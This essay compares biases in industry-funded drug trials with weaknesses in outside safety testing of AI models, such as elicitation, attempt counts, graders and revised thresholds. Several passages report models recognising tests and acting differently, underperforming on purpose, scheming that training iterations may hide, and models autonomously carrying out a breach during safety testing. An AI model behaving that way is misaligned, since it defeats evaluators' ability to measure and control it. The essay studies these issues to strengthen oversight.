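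Jonathan Sterne took the other side, arguing that skilled professionals tend to run company trials and follow detailed procedures. Sterne saw little evidence that these trials were more often flawed in their methods or more often fraudulent. In Sterne's view, the problems were mainly unpublished studies, selective reporting of outcomes and the choice of comparator. For example, if the maker of the flu drug Tamiflu left negative trials unpublished, the published ones may still be sound, but a meta-analysis that omits the rest would be biased. Sterne wanted every Cochrane review to display and discuss conflicts of interest. Heavy industry funding would then be a reason to search harder for missing results, but not a reason to dismiss the evidence.

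Much of this dispute depends on how much reviewers can find out. If they can find missing trials and recognise a poor comparator, marking a trial down for its funding adds nothing and is unfair to a company that behaved well. Otherwise, a sponsored trial may get a better rating than it deserves. Lundh's results support Bero's view that the usual checks miss some bias, while Oostrom's support Sterne's view of where to look for it.

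Sterne's position prevailed in the revised checklist. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the checklist's five areas, and funding is not among them. Critics had pressed for a change, and *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* quotes one who argued that an item on conflicts of interest could capture forms of industry influence that the existing items miss. Lundh and Asbjørn Hróbjartsson have since joined a group developing a separate tool, TACIT, to address conflicts of interest in trials.

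Hróbjartsson and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on when funding from an interested party becomes a problem. They consider it debatable whether the funder's influence over the trial matters more than the money itself. If it does, the first question about a paid AI test is who controlled it. They also count free drugs, equipment, statistical analysis and medical writing as financial support. The free tokens and computing power that AI developers give evaluators would fit the same category.

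Financial ties to a company may also matter when that company is not paying for the study. Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe an analysis of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were about three times higher when an investigator had a financial tie. Adjusting for who funded the trial did not weaken the association. This does not prove that the ties caused the results, since companies may seek out researchers who already work on promising drugs. But the association is a reason to examine Accenture's consulting business with Anthropic as well as its evaluation fee.

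## Can a test be designed to favour the developer?

Company-funded drug trials do very well on quality checks, but those checks mostly don't assess whether a trial's design favours one drug. Researchers can assign patients at random, keep everyone unaware of who is taking which drug, and report every figure accurately, even when the design gives the rival drug little chance of performing better.

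### Weak rivals, convenient patients and short trials

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly with one another. Of the 42 reports found, 33 had company funding. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, with the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged which drug had done better. They chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer funded them.

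Two members of the team then searched the full reports for choices that could have helped the sponsor. Many of these concerned the dose. Research in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses cause more movement disorders with no extra benefit. Its manufacturer kept to 2 to 6 milligrams in two trials. Competitors consistently used more, and several allowed up to 12. Comparisons involving olanzapine often capped it at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20.

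The choice of patients can also favour a company's drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when companies tested several newer drugs against it, so some volunteers may already have taken it without success. Few reports recorded whether the trial had excluded these people. The length of a trial matters too, because doctors have to raise the dose of some drugs gradually. In a short trial, such a drug may reach its full effect only near the end, while a rival that needs no build-up works from the start.

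Heres and colleagues considered most of these problems subtle and saw no deliberate attempt to mislead. They also pointed out that proving a choice had changed a result would require repeating the trial without that choice. Some of the sponsors' wins were probably deserved. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine somewhat more effective than risperidone, quetiapine and two other drugs. Those results held up fairly well when the researchers accounted for industry sponsorship.

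Pfizer's antifungal trials put the comparison drug at a greater disadvantage. They tested Pfizer's drug fluconazole against an older drug, amphotericin B, in cancer patients with low counts of a type of white blood cell. Doctors usually give amphotericin B intravenously, but most patients assigned to it took it by mouth, although the body absorbs it poorly that way. Johansen and Gøtzsche described the problem in 1999. Three of the trials, which supplied 43 per cent of the patients in their meta-analysis, also had a group taking nystatin, a drug that does not work in such patients. The trial reports combined the nystatin and amphotericin B results, which would make amphotericin B look worse. Neither Pfizer nor the trial investigators supplied separate figures, despite repeated requests.

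*Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche, 2006) recounts this history and describes similar flaws in trials of voriconazole, a newer Pfizer drug. In one trial, treatment was planned to last 84 days, but patients given voriconazole took it for 77 days on average and those given amphotericin B took it for only 10. Side effects may explain why many patients stopped taking amphotericin B early, but the trial did not require the usual precautions against them. Few readers seem to have noticed the flaws in the trial. Jørgensen and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen articles that cited it. Eighteen referred to its main conclusions, and none of those 18 criticised its design.

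A company can also avoid testing its product against a rival's. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues, 2010) examined trials involving the 15 companies that had sponsored the most registered trials. In 47 per cent of the 285 trials that compared different active treatments, one company owned all the treatments.

### A lower bar for success

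Many drug trials test whether a new drug works better than the comparator. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by more than a set margin, and the drug succeeds if the data rule that out. This is sensible when the new drug is cheaper or safer than the existing one, but a wide margin can let a much less effective drug succeed. Heres and colleagues found trials in which a drug could succeed with just over 60 per cent of the comparator's effect.

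Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trials PubMed listed for 2011 and analysed the 319 that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. The experimental treatment had a favourable result in about 82 per cent of the 182 company-funded trials and 63 per cent of the rest (odds ratio 2.8, confidence interval 1.7 to 4.7). Trials designed to show that a treatment was equivalent to its comparator, or not much worse (non-inferiority), were also more likely to succeed than trials designed to show that it was better (odds ratio 3.4, confidence interval 1.7 to 7.0). Of the 57 company-funded equivalence and non-inferiority trials, 55 succeeded.

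Companies' choice of the easier design explains little of the gap. They used these designs only somewhat more often than non-profit funders did (31 against 24 per cent), and the odds ratio for company funding was still 2.8 after Flacco and colleagues adjusted for design. Flacco and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining gap came from better-run trials, more promising drugs, other design choices or unpublished failures. In reply, Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) reported in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials* that the new treatment succeeded in 83 per cent of 175 non-inferiority comparisons published between 1993 and 2009, with no important difference between funders. The design therefore seems to make success likely whoever funds the trial.

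### Elicitation in place of dose

A drug company wants its trial to find a benefit, whereas an AI developer does better if an outside evaluator's test for dangerous abilities finds nothing. The developer therefore does not need a weak rival for comparison. It gets a favourable result whenever the evaluator fails to elicit everything the model can do, so elicitation has roughly the same role as dose in a drug trial.

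METR (2024) gave three reasons for testing models with some enhancement instead of as supplied. Thieves or employees might modify the model. Users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. Evaluators may also worry that a developer has adjusted the model to fail their particular tasks.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a test's result. If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, an evaluator who allows a single attempt will record a 10 per cent success rate. But someone who can make ten independent attempts and recognise success has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

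Weak elicitation also tends to make models look safer than they are. Poor tools or too little time can easily hide an ability that a model has, but they rarely make it seem to have one that it lacks, so the errors don't cancel out over many tests. Even a conscientious evaluator who runs out of time will understate the danger, and the developer will benefit.

METR has described this problem in its own work. In September 2024 it found that OpenAI's o1-preview was no more capable than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities. This was because a little work on the agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, had already raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*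 quotes similar remarks METR made about o3 in April 2025. METR had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple scaffolds, and it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

Heres and colleagues suggested that a drug company ask its rival for the right dose of the rival's drug, since manufacturers know their own products best. AI developers also know how to get good performance from their models, and in 2026 OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its programming agent. But while a drug manufacturer wants its drug to do well, an AI developer may prefer a low score on a test of hacking or virology. The developer has a stronger reason to give good advice on general programming tests, where a high score helps sell the product.

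### Which version, and for how long

The developer controls some parts of a test directly and limits others through the time and computing power it provides.

| Design choice | Nearest counterpart in a drug trial | Who controls it in known arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with or without safeguards | Formulation of the drug | The developer, though evaluators can ask for other versions |
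| Days of access before release | Length of the trial | The developer, which also sets the release date |
| Tools and elicitation | Dose | Mostly the evaluator; OpenAI offered suggestions to SecureBio and a setup guide to METR |
| Number of test requests | Number of patients | The evaluator, within its time and computing budget |
| Earlier model used for comparison | Comparator | The evaluator can use any public model but needs a developer's help with unreleased ones |
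| Risks in scope | Patients and conditions studied | The developer chooses whom to invite; evaluators usually choose tests within their field |

The choice of which version to test can change the result. SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra that appeared only with the filters off. If OpenAI had supplied only the protected versions, SecureBio would have accurately reported no fault in them. Testing only an unprotected version, however, can't show how well the protections work.

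The version tested may also be older than the product. In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved during development) one week before OpenAI released the model. METR's access has improved since the o3 test that April. When it evaluated GPT-5 that August, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

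By June 2026, METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version it called "railfree", the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). The embedded programmes of that autumn extended its access. These additions fill real gaps, but the developer supplies the questionnaire answers, so an evaluator that relies on them is partly trusting the developer.

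### Before and after the final version

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues against testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Even a generous test can come too late at that stage, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a test of the model alone does not examine those. Some models can also tell when they are being tested.

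Apollo Research's main example was the breach of Hugging Face, which it said arose far too early in development for tests of the final version to catch. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models carried out the breach autonomously during safety testing.

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem that drug trials don't really share because a drug's chemistry is the same whether or not anyone is studying it. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception might appear harmless when tested and behave differently in use. The same month, it found that Meta's Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any model it had previously assessed. The developer can make such behaviour easier to detect by giving evaluators the model's raw reasoning or access to its internal workings.

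Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how developers who see alarming behaviour during training may change the training to remove it. Each change can be reasonable, but after many rounds the final model may have learned to look harmless without being so. An outsider who sees only that model would not know how many rounds there had been. Apollo Research thinks scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, is probably easier to detect during training, though it is very uncertain about this.

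Apollo Research had an interest in making these arguments because it wanted to do this kind of work, and it announced its pilot at OpenAI seven weeks after the September article. But the argument about procedures is hard to dispute whoever makes it, since an evaluator who only questions a model cannot learn how the company monitors its models.

Scores can also go out of date after release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes retesting when developers make significant changes, such as connecting a model to web search or letting customers train it further. If a developer advertises a score from before such an upgrade, the score applies to a less capable system than the one on sale.

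### Earlier models and excluded risks

Evaluators often compare a new model with earlier ones. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.5 with baselines that included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo's main finding on GPT-5.6 Sol was no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the tested baselines (*Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments).

A finding of no evidence of a difference resembles a non-inferiority result but supports a weaker claim. A non-inferiority trial has to rule out a difference larger than a set margin, whereas a test may find no evidence of a difference because it was too small or too easy. Apollo Research's tests may well have been strong enough, but to judge that, readers would need to know how large an increase in risk the tests could have detected.

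Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, and the tests cannot detect a difference that small. After five releases the risk would be about 61 per cent higher, although no single comparison had shown an increase. Comparing every new model with the same early model would make the trend easier to see.

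A test may also treat models unequally. A reader commenting on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* noticed that METR appeared to have allowed those two models 16 million tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million. The reader wasn't sure they had understood the figures correctly, and the difference may not have mattered. If it did, it made the newer models look more capable, which is an error on the side of caution in a test for danger. Giving the older model the larger budget would have hidden an increase in danger.

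A developer can favour its own model by choosing what a test covers, much as a convenient choice of patients can favour a drug in a trial. A developer that invites biologists but no computer security experts will receive no outside findings about hacking. Within a field, blunt requests for harmful help are easy cases because developers train models to refuse them. A test made up of such requests would produce a high refusal rate but reveal little about how the model responds to an attacker who takes time to disguise the request. Even when the risks are well chosen, the choice of metric and pass mark can still favour the developer.

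### What 100 clean results can rule out

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests, and the model passes if it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, its chance of passing is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A model with a failure rate of 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million requests, would pass about 37 per cent of the time.

If a model's true failure rate is about 3 per cent, the chance of getting 100 clean results is 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 100 clean results are therefore compatible with any true failure rate from zero to about 3 per cent. A 3 per cent rate would produce 30,000 failures over a million similar requests.

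If a model passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. An evaluator would therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure to set the limit at one in 10,000, which would still allow 100 failures in a million requests. Evaluators can run that many tests automatically, but not by having specialists question the model by hand.

The calculation also relies on favourable assumptions about the tests. If the 100 requests are rewordings of five basic ideas, they may provide little more information than five tests. Real attackers do not choose requests at random, and once they find one that works they can use it again. The limit of 3 per cent applies only to requests like those in the test.

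A small search for failures in an AI model is more likely to find none, and it also costs the developer less. By contrast, a drug company trying to prove that its drug is superior has a reason to pay for a large trial, because one with too few patients can fail to confirm that a good drug works.

### Security, cost and speed

Developers often have good reasons to keep a test narrow or short. Competitors could use large amounts of a model's raw reasoning to copy its abilities, and a few sentences may be enough to reveal an important training method. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a conflict between evaluators' need for access and developers' concerns about privacy and security. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, since a developer that sees the test questions could train a model to answer them.

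Tests may also be short or narrow for practical reasons. Testing a finished model can delay its release, and Axios reported that rapid development and rising computing costs are putting pressure on evaluators. A narrow scope may reflect differences in expertise between the developer and the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessment complements internal testing, and that it may help most in highly specialised or classified areas where the developer lacks data or expertise. Limited time and access also affect evaluators that are not seeking a fee. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, includes the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that lack enough time and model access for rigorous tests.

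A developer with a good reason for restricting a test is less to blame, but the result is no more informative. A week is too short to study some abilities, whether the developer was protecting trade secrets, hurrying to release a product or hoping for a low score.

Some restrictions are also avoidable. Apollo Research suggests evaluators could analyse sensitive data on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much they can take away, and begin with older training runs whose secrets matter less. They could also work during training, which should not delay the release. Financial auditors and chip factories already handle comparably valuable information. If a developer has rejected such arrangements without giving a reason, its claim that security or speed made the restrictions necessary is weaker.

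## Can the choice of what is measured decide the answer?

Even an evaluator with enough time and the right version of a model ends up with many numbers, and someone has to decide which one counts as the result. Drug researchers, who face the same decision, are supposed to name the deciding outcome, called the primary endpoint, in the protocol before they see any data, because anyone who measures enough things will probably find one that looks good.

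Suppose a company tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Half of the false positives will favour the drug, so each outcome has a 2.5 per cent chance of making it look effective. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but a company that can choose which outcome to count after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding one that favours the drug.

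### Surrogates, composites and switched outcomes

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but they can improve while patients get worse. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

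A composite endpoint counts several kinds of event together, which gives a trial more events to analyse. In a hypothetical trial with two groups of 1,000 patients, 20 die in each group, but the drug cuts hospital admissions from 100 to 70. If no patient has both events, the total falls from 120 to 90, and the company can report a 25 per cent reduction in "death or hospital admission" even though the drug did not reduce deaths.

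A company can openly choose a surrogate or composite endpoint in the protocol. Outcome switching means reporting different endpoints from those in the protocol, and it is harder to spot because most readers see only the published article.

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, avoided this problem by using the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark. They compared protocols from 1994 and 1995 with the published articles on 102 trials. Eighty-two of the trials named a primary outcome in the protocol, the article or both. In 51 of those, or 62 per cent, the primary outcome differed between the two. Researchers had demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials and left one out of the article in 20. In 11, the article had a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. None of the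 articles mentioned a change. When Chan's team asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 49 replied, and 42 of them wrongly said no.

Researchers were also more likely to report an outcome in full if it was statistically significant (odds ratio 2.4 for benefits and 4.7 for harms). But while 16 trials had changes to their primary outcomes that favoured significant results, 14 had changes that favoured non-significant ones, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Some protocols had been vague, and some changes may have had good reasons, such as a measurement that proved impossible. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* collected similar comparisons, in which 40 to 62 per cent of studies had changed, added or omitted a primary outcome.

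Company files show more closely how a sponsor behaves. The American health insurer Kaiser Foundation Health Plan sued Pfizer over the epilepsy drug gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, and the case made internal protocols and research reports public. Vedula, Bero and colleagues (2009) compared these documents with the published articles on four uses that US regulators had not approved, including preventing migraine and treating bipolar disorder. They had internal documents for 20 trials, 12 of which had been published, according to a summary by Hugentobler (2010) in *SLR*.

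In eight of those 12, the article's primary outcome differed from the protocol's. The 12 protocols had named 21 primary outcomes, of which six were missing from the articles and four became secondary. The articles named 28 primary outcomes, 12 of them new. The pattern favored significant results more clearly than in Denmark. Trials whose planned primary outcome had not reached significance were either never published in full or published with a different primary outcome.

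Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013) later examined which patients were counted in tr analyses, in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*. They looked for the "intention-to-treat" analysis, which should include every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to. The documents for nine trials contained six definitions of the term, and none matched the accepted one. In two of the three trials where both the protocol and the article gave a definition, the definitions differed. For one bipolar disorder trial, the company's internal report recorded 42 randomised patients, while the article recorded 25.

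Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, the company pointed out that the 2009 study grew out of a report written for litigation. That is a fair point, since Kay Dickersin, one of the researchers, had prepared a report for the lawyers suing Pfizer. But the findings are mostly counts of what two sets of documents contain, so other people can check them.

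Neither study isolates the sponsor's influence. All the gabapentin trials had the same sponsor, so there is no comparison group, and a company whose files come out in court may not be typical. Chan's sample included trials with other funders. Industry alone funded 61 per cent of the trials with changed primary outcomes and 49 per cent of the others, but that difference amounts to about six trials and could easily be chance. Chan and colleagues also found no significant link between funding and the degree of selective reporting. This fits Lundh's Cochrane review, in which industry trials did no worse than others on the check for selective reporting.

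Outcome switching therefore looks common among researchers, whoever pays them. The gabapentin files are better evidence of how a sponsor can use it when a trial fails.

### One attempt or a hundred

An AI evaluator has to make similar choices, starting with how many attempts to count. Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a model to do something it should refuse. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully publish either 2 per cent or 87 per cent for the same model.

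The choice also affects how large an improvement looks. The table shows the chance of at least one success for models with three different success rates on a single attempt.

| Attempts | Model that fails 2% of the time | Model that fails 1% of the time | Model that fails 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 18% |

A developer that cuts the success rate of a single attack attempt from 2 to 1 per cent can advertise a 50 per cent reduction, but the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts falls only from 87 to 63 per cent. The 100-attempt figure overstates the risk if the developer closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, while the one-attempt figure greatly understates it if someone can automate the attack.

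Evaluators cannot tell from an average success rate of 2 per cent how many harmful requests will eventually work if an attacker keeps repeating them. If every request has an independent 2 per cent chance of working on each try, 87 per cent will have worked at least once after 100 tries each. If 2 out of every 100 requests always work and the other 98 never do, only 2 per cent will have worked, because repeating a failed request gains the attacker nothing. The result could also fall anywhere between these extremes, so evaluators need to repeat the same requests many times to find out. Attackers who learn from their failures may do better than any of these figures.

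Developers sometimes test a model without giving it repeated attempts. In the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. Anthropic believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

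### Averages, proxies and graders

An average over many kinds of request has the same weakness as a composite endpoint. If a model refuses every request in nine categories of harm and 80 per cent of those in the tenth, its average refusal rate is 98 per cent. That figure is accurate but would be a poor guide to the model's safety if the tenth category were biological weapons. Reporting the score for the worst category avoids this problem, but if each category has few requests, that score may be partly due to bad luck.

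A multiple-choice test is cheap, quick to score and easy to repeat, but it is a surrogate for the real concern, which is whether someone could use the model to do practical work. A model might answer virology questions better than experts do and still be a poor guide for a novice in a laboratory, or it might answer them badly and still be useful to someone who knows what to ask. A developer can therefore cite a low score as reassurance and dismiss a high one as unrealistic. Either argument can be reasonable on its own, but a developer that uses whichever one suits the latest score will always reach a reassuring conclusion.

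The grader can change the result too. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to harmful requests, of which 10 contain complete instructions and another 20 contain part of them. A strict grader will record a 10 per cent success rate for the attacker, and a lenient one will record 30 per cent. SecureBio faced this kind of difficulty with models that refused a request and then partly fulfilled it. Many evaluators now use another AI model as the grader, which makes large tests affordable. But if that model misses a third of the harmful answers, the evaluator will report a rate of 2 per cent when the true rate is 3 per cent.

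Developers can deal with some of these choices by reporting more than one figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about the same with them. Reporting only the result with safeguards would have hidden an increase in the underlying ability.

### Thresholds that changed shortly before a release

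Even after everyone agrees on a score, someone must decide what score is dangerous. The large developers set their capability thresholds in published frameworks, which they write and revise themselves. At least four of these revisions came about a week or less before a release they applied to.

| Date | Change | Next release affected | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework | o3 and o4-mini, one day later | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
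| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed the insider threats that its ASL-3 security standard covers | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | The relevant dangers depend little on theft by insiders |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic clarified how much AI must speed up AI progress to cross a threshold | Claude Mythos Preview, five days later | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.8, two days later | A closer match to the threat |

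OpenAI made the simplest change by dropping persuasion from the risks it tracked. Its *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) rated the model medium for persuasion, but version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promised stronger requirements for reducing the remaining risks and clearer guidance on evaluation. The next day, OpenAI announced that o3 and o4-mini were below the "High" threshold in all three categories. Mowshowitz remarked on the timing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Those ratings didn't cover persuasion, so they can't show whether o3 would have scored higher on it than o3-mini did.

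In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in ASL-3, a set of defences against misuse and theft that it requires for dangerous models. The old standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new one excluded all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change in its changelog on the grounds that the weapons threat ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for defeating the safeguards than through theft. But a thief with commercial motives might later release the model to everyone, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic met the old standard when it changed the wording. However, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution,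 before it had established that the model needed it.

In April 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The earlier wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace at which AI improves. Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is probably harder to satisfy because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic said on its website that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*.

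Anthropic revised the same threshold again on 8 July. Under the new version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend might well continue without accelerating, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The new wording made the weapons threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Now the model must be able to replace scarce specialists throughout the work of designing and deploying a weapon. But the potential damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it. Anthropic printed both versions side by side in the Opus 4.8 system card, called the change a clarification, and said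 that its earlier arguments for why models fell short would also work under the new definition.

That is plausible for Opus 4.8, which was less capable than Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had already assessed under the old wording. The definition matters more for stronger models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines a later case in which Anthropic had to judge whether a model could replace such specialists and concluded that it could not.

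There is no public evidence in any of the four cases that a model would have failed under the old wording and passed under the new one. The timing alone is weak evidence of a motive because developers release models often. If a company releases a major model every six weeks, a policy change on a random date has a one-in-six chance of falling in the week before a release. Developers may also notice that a definition is unclear only when they try to apply it to a new model.

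But that is also when the developer has the most to gain from a convenient definition. Anthropic published more than 200 pages of results for Opus 4.8 two days after changing the weapons threshold, so it had almost certainly seen most of them when it made the change. Drug researchers set their endpoints before seeing the data so that readers don't have to guess at their motives.

The consequences of crossing a threshold can also change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the February 2026 rewrite of the policy turned some of Anthropic's unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. A developer with fewer commitments tied to a test result has less reason to dispute it.

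Anthropic has also reported something close to outcome switching in a test. Its original policy specified placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy. In the policy's first year, Anthropic used different tasks, which it believed were a stronger test, without first revising the policy. It said the policy could be read as requiring that revision. Unlike the researchers in Chan's Danish sample, Anthropic disclosed the change, so readers can debate whether it was an improvement.

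### Why AI developers have more freedom

Drug companies usually choose endpoints from a short list that regulators and specialists in the disease already recognise. AI developers have no such list. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot say in advance exactly which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also warns that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

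Medicine also has better evidence for what a score means. Researchers have followed enough patients to estimate how many strokes a given fall in blood pressure prevents. Nobody can estimate how many more attacks would follow from a ten-point rise on a virology test, and hopefully there will never be enough attacks to make that possible. An AI safety threshold therefore depends on expert judgement about a surrogate measure that no one has checked against the real outcome. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, so that it would not rely on such assessments alone.

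Tests also become outdated quickly. Once models score near the top, a test can no longer distinguish between them, and evaluators have to replace it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It added that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. These problems are real, but frequent replacement also makes it easy to drop a test that has begun to give unwelcome results.

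A developer can replace a test and still keep its results comparable if it runs the old and new versions on the same model and publishes both results. The same method works when it changes a threshold. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic printed both definitions but did not set out its case separately under each. If it had, readers could have judged whether the new wording made any difference.

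## Who decides which results the public sees?

An outside evaluator can run a fair test and fix the scoring in advance, but readers will still be misled if only some of the results are published. To measure this selection, researchers need a complete set of results to compare with the published ones. For drugs, the best complete sets are in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. A company seeking approval must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, including the failures. The FDA also receives the protocols before the trials begin, so a company can't easily hide a trial or switch its endpoint.

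### The missing antidepressant trials

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the journal articles on the same trials. The FDA judged that the drug had clearly beaten the placebo on the planned primary outcome in 51 per cent of the trials. Among the trials published in journals, 94 per cent appeared successful. Twenty-three trials, nearly all of them unsuccessful, were never published, and another 11 unsuccessful trials were published as successes.

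The selection also made the drugs look stronger. Turner's team measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients' scores vary. The drugs did work better than placebo, but the average advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so doctors who relied on the journals would have overestimated it by about a third.

The inflation varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reanalysed the same data, found that switching from published to FDA figures cut the estimated effect of nefazodone by 41 per cent, which means the published figures had overstated it by about 69 per cent. For fluoxetine (Prozac), the cut was only 10 per cent. All the fluoxetine trials had been published, so that smaller inflation must have come from how the articles reported their results.

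Turner's team could not tell how many of the missing trials the companies had held back and how many the journals had turned down. All the trials came from companies seeking approval, so the comparison also can't show whether academics would have published their failed trials more often. But the results are consistent with Oostrom's finding that selective publication accounts for most of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials.

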